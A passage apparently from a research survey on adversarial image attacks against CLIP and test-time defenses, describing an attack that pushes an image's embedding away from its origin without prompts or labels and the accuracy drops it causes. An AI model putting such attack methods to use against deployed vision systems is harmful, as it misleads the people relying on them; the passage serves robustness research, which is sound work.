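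Keeping the prompts secret would save some images but not most of them. Xing and colleagues note that some work on prompt tuning assumes an attacker who knows the model but not the user's prompts. *ATAC* includes an attack that uses neither prompts nor labels and only pushes the image's embedding as far as possible from where it started. At 4/255, it cut plain CLIP's average accuracy on six datasets from about 61% to 10%. An attack that used the true labels cut it to 0.03%.

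A caption written for the specific image by someone other than the attacker would restrict the attacker more than class prompts do, but TTC, ATAC, SCC, MAC and CLIPure don't accept such a caption as input. LGAP does, but Singh and Subramanyam tested it only with captions derived from the images.
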